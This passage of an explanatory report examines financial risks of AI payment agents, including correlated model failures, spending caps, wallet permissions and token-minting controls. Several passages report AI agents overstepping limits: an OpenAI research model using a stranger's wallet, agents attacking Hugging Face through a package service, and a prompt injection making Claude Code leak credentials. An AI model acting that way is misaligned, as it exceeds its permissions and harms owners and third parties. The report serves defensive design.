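Agents can also trigger each other's actions in a loop. For example, one agent might reorder stock whenever its records show a shortage, while another returns stock whenever it sees what looks like a duplicate order. Each return creates a shortage, which prompts a reorder that looks like a duplicate and is returned. The company keeps paying for deliveries even though both agents are following their instructions.

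The number of payments that result from one mistaken payment depends on m, the average number of further payments each payment causes. The total, including the first, is 1 + m + m² + …, which comes to 2 if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until the money runs out or something stops the agents. If m is 2, ten rounds of further payments bring the total to 2,047.

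The evidence here from AI agents shows one agent triggering another, but not a runaway loop. Grok's replies led Bankrbot to launch tokens and later to send money away, but a person's post started each launch or transfer that the press described. The stock agents above are hypothetical, and the case for worrying about runaway loops between payment agents also rests on hypothetical examples.

### Do copies of one model fail together?

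Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people run copies of the same agent, each with a daily cap of $100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of wasting the full amount. If the copies fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day and their owners lose about $1,000 in total. If a shared fault makes all the copies fail together, one day in 1,000, the long-run average loss is the same, but the owners lose $1 million in a single day, even though every cap has worked.

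The shared fault could be in the software around the model. For example, OpenClaw's mishandling of group-chat messages affected all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language models trade alike. They gave the models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between a stock's price and its fair value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trading explained by the price gap, then compared the rest across models.

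If the leftover behaviour were independent, it would largely cancel out in a big crowd of traders. If it is correlated, some of it remains however many traders there are. With N traders, the variance of their average leftover behaviour is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single trader and ρ is the average correlation between two traders. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. The seven models had a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, so adding more of them could remove only about half of the variance.

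Models that scored higher on general tests were more correlated with each other. Having the same maker did not significantly increase the correlation, so switching to another company's model may protect an owner less than expected.

This result is weaker than it first looks because the 21 pairs in the analysis are not independent. They come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. Two models would also look correlated if both responded sensibly to an analyst's view, so the leftover behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake.

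Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market in which AI traders all running on the same model gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The stock's fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the fair value, because in this case the agents acted alike and were right about the value.

In another version, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on the lower figure. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were harmless.

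This is good evidence that agents can fail together when they all read the same false information. It doesn't show that people would do better, because the random traders in the comparison did not read the comments. Each condition also had only three runs.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders varied less than human ones, relied more on fundamental values and did not reproduce large bubbles. A market with more AI traders might therefore have fewer bubbles but be more exposed to errors they share. Both studies used simulated markets, and the idea that thousands of payment agents could empty their owners' wallets on the same day is still an analogy drawn from those markets.

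### Why a loss on paper can exceed the cash taken

The loss estimate also needs a realistic value for each action. For a token, the latest price can be very misleading.

Many automated exchanges set prices with what is called the constant-product formula. A pool holds x tokens and y dollars' worth of another currency, and every trade must leave x × y unchanged, ignoring fees. Someone who sells s tokens to the pool therefore receives

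cash = y × s / (x + s)

A pool that holds 1 million tokens and $100,000 has a price of 10 cents per token. Suppose a thief takes another 1 million tokens from an agent, worth $100,000 at that price. When the thief sells them to the pool, it holds 2 million tokens and has to keep $50,000 so that its token balance multiplied by its dollar balance stays the same. The thief receives the other $50,000, and the price falls to 2.5 cents. If the thief had taken 4 million tokens, worth $400,000 at the original price, selling them would have raised $80,000. No sale to this pool could raise more than the $100,000 it contains.

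This could explain why Lobstar Wilde's tokens, which SolanaFloor estimated were worth $441,000 on paper, sold for only about $40,000. A single sale to a single pool of this kind would raise about that much if the pool held about $44,000 and a tenth as many tokens as the agent gave away. The real sale may have involved several trades and pools, so this calculation only shows that the two figures are compatible.

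Splitting a sale into smaller pieces does not by itself bring in more money. In the example, selling the million tokens in two halves brings in $33,333 and then $16,667, for the same total of $50,000. The seller does better only if other people buy between the sales and push the price back up. An agent that mistakenly sells a large holding within a few seconds gives them no time to buy.

A mistaken purchase can look profitable. If an agent wrongly spends $50,000 in the original pool, it receives 333,333 tokens at an average of 15 cents and drives the price up to 22.5 cents. Monitoring software that uses the latest price would value the tokens at $75,000 and report a gain of $25,000, but the agent could not sell them for that much. If other holders sell first, it may not even get its $50,000 back.

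Knight lost only about 7% of its unwanted positions, which came to about $6.65 billion, because it could sell the shares it had bought and buy back the ones it had sold short. Its own orders had probably made the prices worse, since in 37 of the stocks it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. But if an agent makes a payment and gets nothing in return, its owner loses the whole amount.

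### What central banks and standard-setters say

Central banks worry mainly about agents that act alike. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) covered AI in the financial system. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'* reports the Bank's warning that AI could cause correlated behaviour.

A year later, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as financial firms deployed more advanced AI. It asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. In April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus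 on herding, in which traders move in the same direction and can make a selloff worse.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running one of these efforts, *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The BIS plans to compare the agents with traders that follow simple rules, find out what makes the agents act alike and see whether they amplify a shock. The project was still under way in June 2026.

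That month, in *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that agents responding similarly to the same trigger could amplify volatility in markets already under stress (Breeden, 2026). She suggested studying controls that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Her warning was about what agents might do once firms let them trade. She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and she cited no market disruption that agents had caused.

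The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, although more than half of those were still running pilots.

The same article covers *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally. The draft warns that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" and lists 12 voluntary practices for firms.

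The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026 and strengthened the parts about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should decide in advance when an agent needs human approval, and should supervise agents more closely where risks are higher. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". According to the final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), highly autonomous agents may act "outside intended boundaries".

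The FSB's practices are for individual firms, but much of the central banks' concern is about many firms at once. A bank could follow all 12 practices and still use the same model as its competitors. Similarly, the owners in the invented example lost $1 million on a day when all their caps worked.

### Checks can be fast too

Speed also has safety advantages. The Financial Stability Board notes that a firm without AI may be less able to monitor and manage risks such as fraud. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the June draft as encouraging banks to use AI to watch other AI, because people can review only a limited amount.

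When an automatic check before each payment catches an error, the time until the agent stops is zero in the loss estimate. In the example of the wrong bank account, software that compared the account number with a verified record would have blocked the first $50 payment.

Knight's case supports this argument. The SEC criticised the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. A computer can make that comparison almost instantly, and it would have shown a huge mismatch soon after the market opened. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group even had a control that automatically stopped some strategies from trading when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

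However, a fast check stops only the errors it can detect. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong payments. If its misses were random, five wrong payments in a row would all get through once in 100,000 times. But an agent that repeats an error sends the same kind of payment each time, so a check that cannot detect the first one will probably miss the other 1,199.

Different firms' checks could also miss the same things if the firms rely on the same models to manage their risks. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB, criticised the June draft for leaving out this "correlated control failure", although the draft did consider what happens when firms trade using the same models.

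False alarms also make fast payments hard to check. An agent that makes two payments a second makes 172,800 a day. If the check wrongly blocks one valid payment in 1,000, someone has to review about 173 blocked payments every day. Loosening the check would reduce that number but would probably let more wrong payments through.

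## How do permission limits and spending caps work, and where do they fail?

A spending cap can limit a loss without detecting the error behind it, because it only checks amounts against a limit. Suppose a small company's agent buys supplies and online services from an account that holds $50,000. The owner caps spending at $500 per payment and $1,000 per day. If both caps work, a fault that could have emptied the account costs at most $1,000 on the first day. Whether they work depends largely on where the owner puts them.

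### Five places to put a limit

| Where the limit is | What applies it | How a payment can still exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model | The model forgets or misreads the instruction |
| The application | Code running alongside the model | The agent changes the code or pays by another route |
| A policy service before the signer | A separate server | The agent can change the settings or use another key |
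| The card issuer or wallet contract | The issuer's systems, or code on the blockchain | The owner set the limit too high or left something out |
| The deposit | The balance | Someone adds money, or the account allows credit |

A spending limit has to hold even when the agent makes a mistake, and an agent that is wrong about a payment may also be wrong about its limit. An instruction such as "never spend more than $500" helps the agent plan but doesn't enforce the limit. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and still sold stock below cost. If the prompt is the only safeguard, one bad tool call could cost the company all $50,000.

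Coinbase's payment software enforces spending limits in the application. According to *Configure Your x402 Client*, the code reserves the amount before each payment, then confirms or cancels the reservation once it has the result. If the result is unclear, the amount stays reserved, so a dropped connection makes the agent underspend rather than exceed its limit. The TypeScript version has these controls, but the Python version does not yet.

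Permission limits and spending caps in an application's code work only while every payment goes through that code. An agent that can edit files might raise the limit, and one that can run programs might send its own request to the component that signs payments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a hidden instruction got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret credentials from a file and leak them through "ping", a network command it could run without approval. If the file had contained a wallet's private key, the attacker could have signed payments elsewhere, and the application's cap would not have applied to them.

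A policy service runs on a separate computer and passes a request to the signer only if the request is within the limits. Masumi, which makes payment software for agents, keeps a separate budget for each combination of API key, wallet, blockchain and asset. Masumi's */x402-budgets* documents the command that sets the amount remaining in a budget. The agent's key must not be able to use that command, or the agent could refill its own budget.

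A card issuer or wallet contract checks the payment even if the request bypasses the owner's software. Depositing less money is even simpler, because an account with $1,000 can't lose $50,000 and nobody has to write a rule or convert units. But other people can add to the balance, as strangers did for Lobstar Wilde, and an account billed later, like the one in the DN42 case, has no balance to run out.

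Security engineers call the requirement that every request pass through the check "complete mediation". OpenAI had restricted its agents' direct internet connections before they attacked Hugging Face, but the agents could still reach a package service that made requests for them. The supplies agent might have a similar way around its wallet's caps, such as a card saved with an online shop or a login to a cloud provider.

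### Session keys and wallet permissions

An agent that holds the private key to an ordinary Ethereum account can spend everything in it, but an account that is a smart contract can apply its own rules. ERC-4337, which OpenZeppelin's *Account Abstraction* describes as widely adopted, standardises how such accounts receive requests. Buterin, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *EIP-4337*, an early draft, set out the basic steps:

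1. The agent writes and signs a request.
2. A service called a bundler collects requests and sends them to a shared contract, the EntryPoint.
3. The EntryPoint calls the owner's account, which checks the signature and any other rules in its code.
4. If the request passes, the EntryPoint calls the account again and the account makes the payment.

A session key is a temporary key that the account accepts only for certain requests. The supplies agent's key might allow payments of up to $500 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to 12 suppliers until Friday. The owner keeps the main key where the agent can't reach it.

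The early draft doesn't let the checks in step 3 read the current time or other contracts' changing data, because the answers could differ between a bundler's test run and the real transaction. A daily cap depends on the time and a dollar cap on a volatile token depends on a price, so the account has to check both in step 4, where a failed payment still costs a fee. For expiry, the account instead returns the times between which the request is valid, according to *ERC-4337* (2025), a guide to a later version. An end time of zero means no end, so a developer who leaves the field at zero may create a key that never expires.

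*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), still a draft, proposes a common way for apps to request such permissions from a wallet. The app specifies its session account, the type of permission, the amount and, optionally, an expiry time. Once the user accepts the request, the session account can spend within those terms without further approval until the permission expires or the user revokes it. One example allows an app to spend 1 ETH within an hour.

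Ethereum's *ERC-7715* page leaves enforcement to the wallet and warns that users must trust the wallet's software. It also lets the wallet grant terms that differ from the app's request. In one example, the app requests an allowance and permits no adjustment, but the wallet grants 65,536 times as much. This is probably an error in the documentation, and both amounts are worth almost nothing, but a real wallet could make the same mistake with larger sums.

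*Recurring x402 payments*, a guide from the crypto wallet company MetaMask, describes a permission that lets an agent spend up to 10 USDC a week for 30 days. Five weekly periods start within those 30 days, so the agent can spend up to 50 USDC. A limit of $1,000 a day over the same 30 days would let the supplies agent spend up to $30,000.

Token allowances, an older tool, let the holder of an ERC-20 token approve another address to take up to a set number of tokens. The approval lasts until that address uses it up or the holder withdraws it. If the supplies agent approves 50,000 USDC for a $20 purchase, the contract that receives the approval can later take the remaining 49,980 USDC. MetaMask's *Pay for an x402 API with Advanced Permissions* avoids this by setting the allowance to the exact price and listing the addresses that may collect the payment.

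A single-use card number limits the damage if a shop leaks it, because no one can charge it again. It doesn't limit how much an agent spends if the agent can keep requesting new numbers, so the issuer has to cap the total across all of the agent's cards.

### Signed mandates in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed permissions called mandates. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Descriptions of the first version mention intent, cart and payment mandates, but FARIGATE, which makes software for checking mandates, points out that version 0.2 works differently.

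AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. In version 0.2, the purchase would work like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one with conditions for the shoes and one with conditions for the payment. The user approves them on a trusted screen. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
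2. When the price falls, the merchant signs the details of the sale, and the agent signs two "closed" mandates for that sale.
3. The merchant checks the sale against the user's conditions for the shoes. The company that supplies the card or other payment credential checks the payment conditions, then releases a credential meant for that sale only.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It requires deterministic code to carry out all the checks and prohibits language models from controlling the trusted screen. It also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

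The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can set the payees, the minimum and maximum payment, the dates, how often the agent may pay, and a total budget. A $500 payment cap is easy to write, but the standard conditions don't include a daily total. To limit spending to $1,000 a day, the owner of the supplies agent could sign a new mandate with that budget each day, or developers could define a new condition.

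The payment limits leave room for a unit error. The specification defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. Software that follows the definition would have to reject that number or read it as about $1, while software that follows the example would read it as $100.50. The specification also gives the budget a currency without saying whether the amount is in dollars or cents. If the owner's software writes $1,000 as 100,000 cents and the verifier reads the number as dollars, the budget becomes $100,000, which is more than the account holds.

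A budget also works only if someone keeps a running total. If the mandate allows two cards from different companies, each company might count only the payments on its own card. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless the last attempt was rejected, but it also says that no one should trust the agent. So the companies that check the mandates need their own records of which ones the agent has used.

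The agent also drafts the mandate that the user signs. If it misunderstands the request and writes $5,000 instead of $500, the protocol will enforce $5,000 unless the user notices the error on the trusted screen.

### What x402 leaves to the wallet

x402 handles the payment but doesn't set the agent's budget. When an agent requests a paid service, the seller's server replies with the amount, the asset and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount, and a service called a facilitator checks it and settles the payment.

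In x402, the facilitator checks the signature, the balance, the amount and the time window. It doesn't check the price against any limit the owner has set, and version 2 of the specification lists "client-side budget management" as out of scope. Each authorisation has a one-time number and an expiry time, which in the specification's example is 65 seconds after the authorisation becomes valid. These stop anyone from using the same authorisation twice, but the agent can sign a new one straight away.

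Wallet software has to supply the limits. Brickken, whose developer kit can pay through x402, calls an agent with no policy "an unbounded spender". The documentation for tx402, a Python library that adds caps to x402, warns that a per-request cap does not limit total spending. Its example sets caps of 50 cents per request and $10 per hour.

A draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, addresses part of the gap. It separates proving that a caller has a valid credential from proving that the caller's owner has authorised it to spend a certain amount. The draft is unfinished, and for now a seller using x402 can't assume that the buyer's agent has a budget.

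### Testing the two caps

This table assumes that the caps work as written and that nobody stops the agent on the first day. For the token row, the owner set the caps at 5,000 and 10,000 tokens when each token cost 10 cents.

| Error | $500 payment cap | $1,000 daily cap | Possible first-day loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $20 payment goes out as $20,000 | Blocks it | Would block it | $0 |
| 32-cent payments go out as $320 | Allows each one | Blocks the fourth | About $960 |
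| The agent repeats a $400 payment | Allows each one | Blocks the third | $800 |
| The token's price rises to 50 cents | Now allows $2,500 | Now allows $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Ten copies repeat a $400 payment, each with its own caps | Allows each one | Blocks each copy's third | $8,000 |
| The agent launches a token for 5 cents in fees | Allows it | Allows it | 5 cents, plus the consequences |

The $500 cap catches a thousandfold error only if the intended payment was more than 50 cents, and many automated payments are smaller. OSS Korea's *x402* (2026), a conference presentation, reports 75.41 million x402 transactions worth $24.24 million over 30 days, or about 32 cents each. A thousandfold error on a payment of that size would come to about $320, which the cap would allow.

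A spending cap can't catch a conversion error if it relies on the same wrong conversion as the payment. Suppose a token divides into a million units but the software treats it as having a billion. An agent trying to send 50 tokens worth $1 each would send 50,000. A cap using the same conversion would record a $50 payment and approve the transfer, even if it emptied the account. Sellers' quotes don't always include the number of decimals, so Brickken's software sets the cap in the token's smallest units, which avoids some of these errors.

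**Repeated payments.** The daily cap limits how fast the loop can spend money, but not the total. At $800 a day, the loop would empty the account on the 63rd day. The first day's loss depends on what counts as a day. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can make two $400 payments at 11:59 p.m. and two more at midnight, losing $1,600 in about a minute. A rolling cap, which counts the previous 24 hours, would block the third payment.

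**Token prices.** A cap written in tokens can also become too strict if the token's price falls. At 2 cents, the 10,000-token cap would allow only $200 a day, too little to pay a $300 invoice. A cap written in dollars depends on a token price that someone may be able to manipulate. In the small exchange pool from the last section, selling a million tokens pushed the price from 10 cents to 2.5 cents. At that price, a $500 cap would let through 20,000 tokens, which would be worth $2,000 once the price recovered.

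Coinbase's *SpendControls* warns that a payment cap set for one asset doesn't limit payments in any other. If the owner names no asset, the software applies the same number of smallest units to every asset. A $500 cap in USDC is 500,000,000 units, but for a dollar token that divides into only 100 units, the same number would allow $5 million. Owners can avoid both problems by setting a separate cap for each asset and using the allowlist to block the rest.

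Ten copies of the supplies agent could together spend $10,000 a day without any copy exceeding its own cap, emptying the account in five days. An agent that can start copies of itself or create new API keys could multiply its budget this way. The copies need one shared cap, and Base's *Call a paid service* recommends keeping a persistent spending total across all the programs that spend. A total kept only in memory would reset to zero after a crash.

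Even a shared cap can fail if the copies pay at the same moment. Ten copies might each read a total of $0, find that a $400 payment is within the $1,000 cap, and pay, spending $4,000 in all. The system therefore has to check the total and reserve the payment in one step, so that the second copy can't read the total until the first has added its payment.

Caps on individual payees can fail to limit total spending, because an agent can pay each of ten suppliers up to the cap. Dakota, a payments company, tells developers to respect both the cap for each payee and the cap for the whole agent. It also counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they fall due. Otherwise, an agent that had spent nothing one day could schedule $5,000 of payments for Friday without using any of Friday's budget.

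Launching a token costs so little that no useful spending cap would block it. The agent's account may not even pay the fee, since ERC-4337 lets someone else cover it. An allowlist is better suited. If the supplies agent can only transfer USDC to 12 suppliers, the signer will reject a contract deployment. Owners whose agents are supposed to issue tokens need more specific controls.

An allowlist for token payments has to check the address that will receive the tokens. To pay a supplier in USDC on Ethereum, an account sends a transaction to the USDC contract and puts the supplier's address in the data. Software that checks only the transaction's recipient would see the USDC contract, which is on the list, and allow a transfer to anyone. The transaction also sends no ether, so a spending cap that counts only ether would allow a transfer of any amount.

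### The case for not trusting the agent

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a general argument for putting limits outside the model. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous, and a model may respond differently to the same request or to a slight rewording of it. If the model decides what the agent may do, its decision depends on how it interprets the instructions each time. A separate program can check every action against a fixed policy, regardless of whether a bad payment results from an attack, a mistake or a goal the owner never intended.

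*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares an agent's model to a computer user who might fall for a phishing email. The agent's software should stay secure even when someone has manipulated the model, just as an operating system should when its user has been fooled.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three mechanisms:

- **Separating instructions from data.** Text in an invoice would not be able to give the agent orders. Databases use a similar separation to stop text typed into a form from running as a command. Nobody has found a way to guarantee this inside a language model, and an invoice with a false account number could still mislead the agent without giving it any orders.
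- **Least privilege.** The agent would get only the permissions its task needs. Software would translate the owner's request into exact rules and verify that they match the request. For the supplies agent, those rules might be the 12 suppliers, USDC only and the two caps.
- **Information flow control.** Software would label data by source and restrict how the agent uses it. An account number from an email, for example, could not become the recipient of a payment unless it matched the company's supplier records. The difficulty is that a model mixes everything it reads, so its output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. Strict rules could then block nearly every payment.

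The paper's evidence is a review of 11 attacks, mostly involving leaked data or hijacked tools. It identifies the security principles each attack violated, but it doesn't test whether a working version of the three mechanisms would have stopped the attacks while still letting the agents complete their tasks.

The argument is strongest for spending caps because "$500" has an exact meaning. The paper contrasts formal rules with instructions such as "do not share sensitive data", which require someone to decide what "sensitive" means. "Pay only what we owe" has the same problem. A signer can enforce a $500 cap without evaluating the purchase, but it can't determine whether the company owes a supplier $300.

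The paper also responds to the objection that capable agents will break out of any system meant to contain them. It attributes the Hugging Face incident to gaps in the restrictions, such as the package service, and argues that better implementation could close them. That explanation is reasonable for one incident, but it doesn't show that engineers can find every gap before an agent does. Owners worried about this can deposit less, because getting around a spending cap doesn't add money to the account.

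### What limits cost

Nik Pash built Lobstar Wilde with few guardrails, and the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua quotes him recommending the same approach to other developers as a way to make agents that don't seem soulless.

People use agents because they can't anticipate every step, and limits block good decisions as well as bad ones. An agent told to buy concert tickets for up to $1,000 will miss a pair at $1,010 that its owner would happily have bought. A supplies agent restricted to 12 suppliers can't switch to a cheaper thirteenth. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that outside controls can make agents less useful.

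Owners who can't predict what a task requires will tend to allow an agent too much or too little. Better software may not solve this soon, because it is hard to turn a loosely worded request into exact permissions. The rest of the agent's conversation might fill some gaps, but, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, it may include untrusted text from outside.

How much a cap interferes with normal payments also depends on how high it is set relative to them. ITC.ua reports that after its mistake, Lobstar Wilde gave people tokens worth about $500 for completing tasks. Its earlier tips had been worth a few hundred dollars. A working cap of $600 per payment would have allowed all of these and blocked the transfer that emptied its wallet, which was worth $250,000 by the lowest estimate. Pash would not have needed to change the agent's personality or even tell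 it about the cap.

Limits can also give an agent more freedom. Isailovic and colleagues proposed ERC-7715 partly because users otherwise have to be online to approve every transaction. An owner who knows that an agent can lose at most $1,000 has less reason to supervise each purchase.

Even when a limit blocks a payment, the agent may look for money elsewhere. The OpenAI research model had no funds for its fees and used a stranger's wallet. After a payment is refused, the software around the agent should end the task or contact the owner rather than let the agent find another way to pay.

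### How to size a cap

An owner can set the caps based on what the agent normally spends and how much the owner can afford to lose. The payment cap should be above nearly all normal payments. To catch an error that multiplies a payment by k, the cap also has to be below k times the smallest normal payment. No single cap can do both if the largest normal payment is more than k times the smallest, so an agent that pays both 10-cent fees and $450 invoices needs a separate cap for each.

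For a cap that resets at midnight, the worst loss is roughly

worst loss = the smaller of the balance and daily cap × (days until someone stops the agent + 1)

The formula adds a day because an error lasting 24 hours usually falls on two calendar dates. It assumes every payment goes through the cap.

Suppose that, apart from buying one $450 licence a year, the supplies agent has made payments of $2 to $120 and never spent more than $280 in a day. The owner checks the account every weekday morning and can afford to lose $1,000.

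| Setting | Original | Resized |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cap | $500 | $150 |
| Daily cap | $1,000 | $300 |
| Balance | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Worst loss if someone stops the agent after one day | $2,000 | $600 |
| Worst loss from Friday morning to Monday morning | $4,000 | $1,000 |

The $300 daily cap alone would allow a $1,200 loss over the weekend, but the lower balance keeps the loss within the owner's limit. The other $49,000 goes into an account the agent can't access. The owner must top up the agent's account by hand because automatic top-ups would restore the risk, as Albergotti found. The annual licence needs the owner's approval.

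The new payment cap would block any thousandfold error, since even the smallest payment would become $2,000. A tenfold error could still get through on payments of up to $15, but it would waste at most $135 each time. An agent that only buys data through x402 could have a much lower cap, such as $5, which would still be about 15 times the average x402 payment.

Past records don't include every legitimate purchase, so the owner should review blocked payments and adjust the caps when the agent's job changes. Raising a cap after each refusal would eventually remove the protection, and an outsider could exploit that habit by getting the agent to request slightly more each time.

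Some companies spend more in a normal day than they can afford to lose. If an agent normally pays out $5,000 a day, evenly over ten hours, and the company can tolerate losing only $2,000, any daily cap high enough to allow the normal payments is too high to contain the loss. An hourly cap of $500 would limit the loss to about $1,500 if someone stopped the agent within two hours. If nobody can respond that quickly, the agent shouldn't make those payments without a person's approval.

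## What would stop an agent from issuing a token it should not?

Spending caps limit the money that leaves an account, and creating tokens uses hardly any. In October 2025, the stablecoin company Paxos accidentally created 300 trillion units of PYUSD, PayPal's dollar stablecoin. The crypto news site Unlock Blockchain puts the network fee for creating them at $2.66.

A control on issuance has to check both the kind of action the agent is taking and the number of units it would create. For a new memecoin, the action matters more. DRB's 100 billion units gave nobody a claim on xAI, and the launch would have been just as unwelcome with a supply of 100. But each unit of PYUSD is supposed to be backed by a dollar, so creating too many is dangerous in itself. The launch tool is the best place to control new tokens, and the contract is the best place to control existing ones.

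### Launching a new token

A launch tool needs evidence that the account's owner wants the token, and that evidence has to come through a channel the agent can't write to. Bankr already requires a one-time login on its website, as part of a location check, before users can launch a token that trades against a tokenized stock such as Tesla's. If Bankr had required a login before any account's first launch, Grok's account could not have launched anything until somebody at xAI signed in.

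A single login shows that the owner agreed to use the service, but not that they want a particular token. To confirm that they do, the tool can show a preview and wait for approval. Base documents this pattern for agent-requested swaps. The tool returns a link, the user approves the swap there, and the agent checks the result. A launch preview should show the name, the ticker, the supply and the wallet that will receive the fees. Mistakes can be permanent, since Bankr doesn't allow changes to a token's image or description after launch.

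If nobody responds to the preview, the tool should cancel the launch. Otherwise, tokens in the name of an account that nobody watches would still appear, only later. When creators on Bankr commit to selling some of their tokens gradually, the sales start only after 48 hours' notice, but Bankr's launch instructions mention no such wait.

Refusing commands from other bots also helps, but Bankr's block on Grok was lost in a rewrite, and a blocklist covers only bots that someone has identified. Bankr could instead accept launch requests only from accounts whose owners have turned launches on. People could still copy a chatbot's suggestion into their own posts, but then it would be clear who was launching the token.

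The tool should also get the owner's consent before it creates a wallet, which Bankr didn't do with Grok's account. Some safeguards at this stage prevent duplicate launches but not unwanted ones. Clanker's *Deploy Token (v3.1.0)*, which documents an older version of its launch interface, requires a 32-character key for each request so that a repeated request doesn't launch a second token.

Bankr leaves much of this to the owner. According to Bankr, a new API key includes permission to launch tokens unless the owner turns it off, although the key can't make transactions until the owner allows them. An owner who allows transactions so that an agent can trade may therefore also let it launch tokens. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists several controls for the whole wallet, including default caps of $500 per transaction and per day, but none specifically for launches. Bankr also pays the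 launch fee, so launches may not count toward those caps.

### Creating more units of an existing token

The simplest control is a fixed supply. Every token launched through Bankr has 100 billion units, and nobody can create more. A stablecoin can't work this way because its supply has to grow when customers deposit dollars. Some tokens have a maximum supply that the issuer can change. In the token standard that Base documents, anyone with the right permission can raise the maximum freely, so it reliably limits an agent only if the agent lacks that permission.

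The contract for USDC, a token issued by the company Circle, lets only approved addresses, called minters, create tokens. Circle gives each minter an allowance, which is the number of tokens it may still create. Every mint reduces the allowance by the amount created, and a request for more than the remaining allowance fails. Changing an allowance requires a separate role, the masterMinter. Circle says the allowance is meant to limit the damage if someone compromises a minter.

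Suppose a shop copies this design for store-credit tokens and gives its agent a quota of 10,000 units. The agent can also burn, or destroy, tokens it owns.

| Agent's request | Result | Quota left | Units in existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mint 4,000 | Succeeds | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Mint 7,000 | Fails | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Burn 1,000 | Succeeds | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Mint 6,000 | Succeeds | 0 | 9,000 |
| Mint 1 | Fails | 0 | 9,000 |

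Burning units doesn't restore the quota, so the quota limits how many units the agent ever creates, not how many exist at one time. If the agent hadn't used any of its quota, the contract would reject an attempt to mint 50,000 units instead of 50, but it would allow 5,000 instead of 5.

The person who sets the quota can make a unit error too. If the token has six decimals, as USDC does, someone who converts the amount to base units twice would give the agent a quota of 10 billion tokens instead of 10,000.

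The agent must not be able to raise its own quota. Circle provides another contract in which addresses called controllers manage the allowances. Each controller handles one minter, and the minter can't do anything on that contract. Circle recommends at least two controllers for each minter. One raises the allowance, while the other signs a removal order for the minter in advance and stores the order for emergencies.

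Topping up a minting allowance also carries a risk, because an agent that keeps retrying a mistaken request could then get it through. Circle's *CCTP limits for burning and minting* notes that a mint above the allowance fails but may succeed on a later retry, once Circle has reset the allowance. Whoever tops up the allowance should first find out why it ran out.

Other systems refill the quota automatically. Hyperlane, which moves tokens between blockchains, describes a limit that returns to its maximum 24 hours after the last use. M0, which makes software for issuing stablecoins, sets a maximum burst and a refill rate per second. If the shop's agent had a burst of 10,000 units and a refill rate of 10,000 a day, it could create 20,000 units in the first 24 hours and 10,000 a day after that. Under Circle's design, it would stop at 10,000 until somebody acted. M0's software has one safer default,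 which is that an issuer with no limit set can't mint.

### How Paxos created 300 trillion dollars

The Paxos error shows what can happen when nothing effectively limits the amount in a valid minting request, although none of the reports about the error mentions an AI agent.

At 3:12 p.m. New York time on 15 October 2025, a Paxos wallet minted 300 trillion PYUSD. The Block's *Paxos mistakenly mints $300 trillion PYUSD on Ethereum, citing tech error* (2025) gives the token's actual market value as $2.6 billion, so the wallet created about 115,000 times that amount.

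The transactions before and after the mistake suggest that Paxos had meant to mint 300 million PYUSD. According to DL News' *Paxos' $300tn stablecoin blunder sparks confusion amid firm's trust charter bid*, the same wallet had burned 300 million PYUSD a few minutes earlier. After the mistake, it burned the 300 trillion and minted 300 million. Paxos described the operation as an internal transfer and blamed a technical error, without explaining it further.

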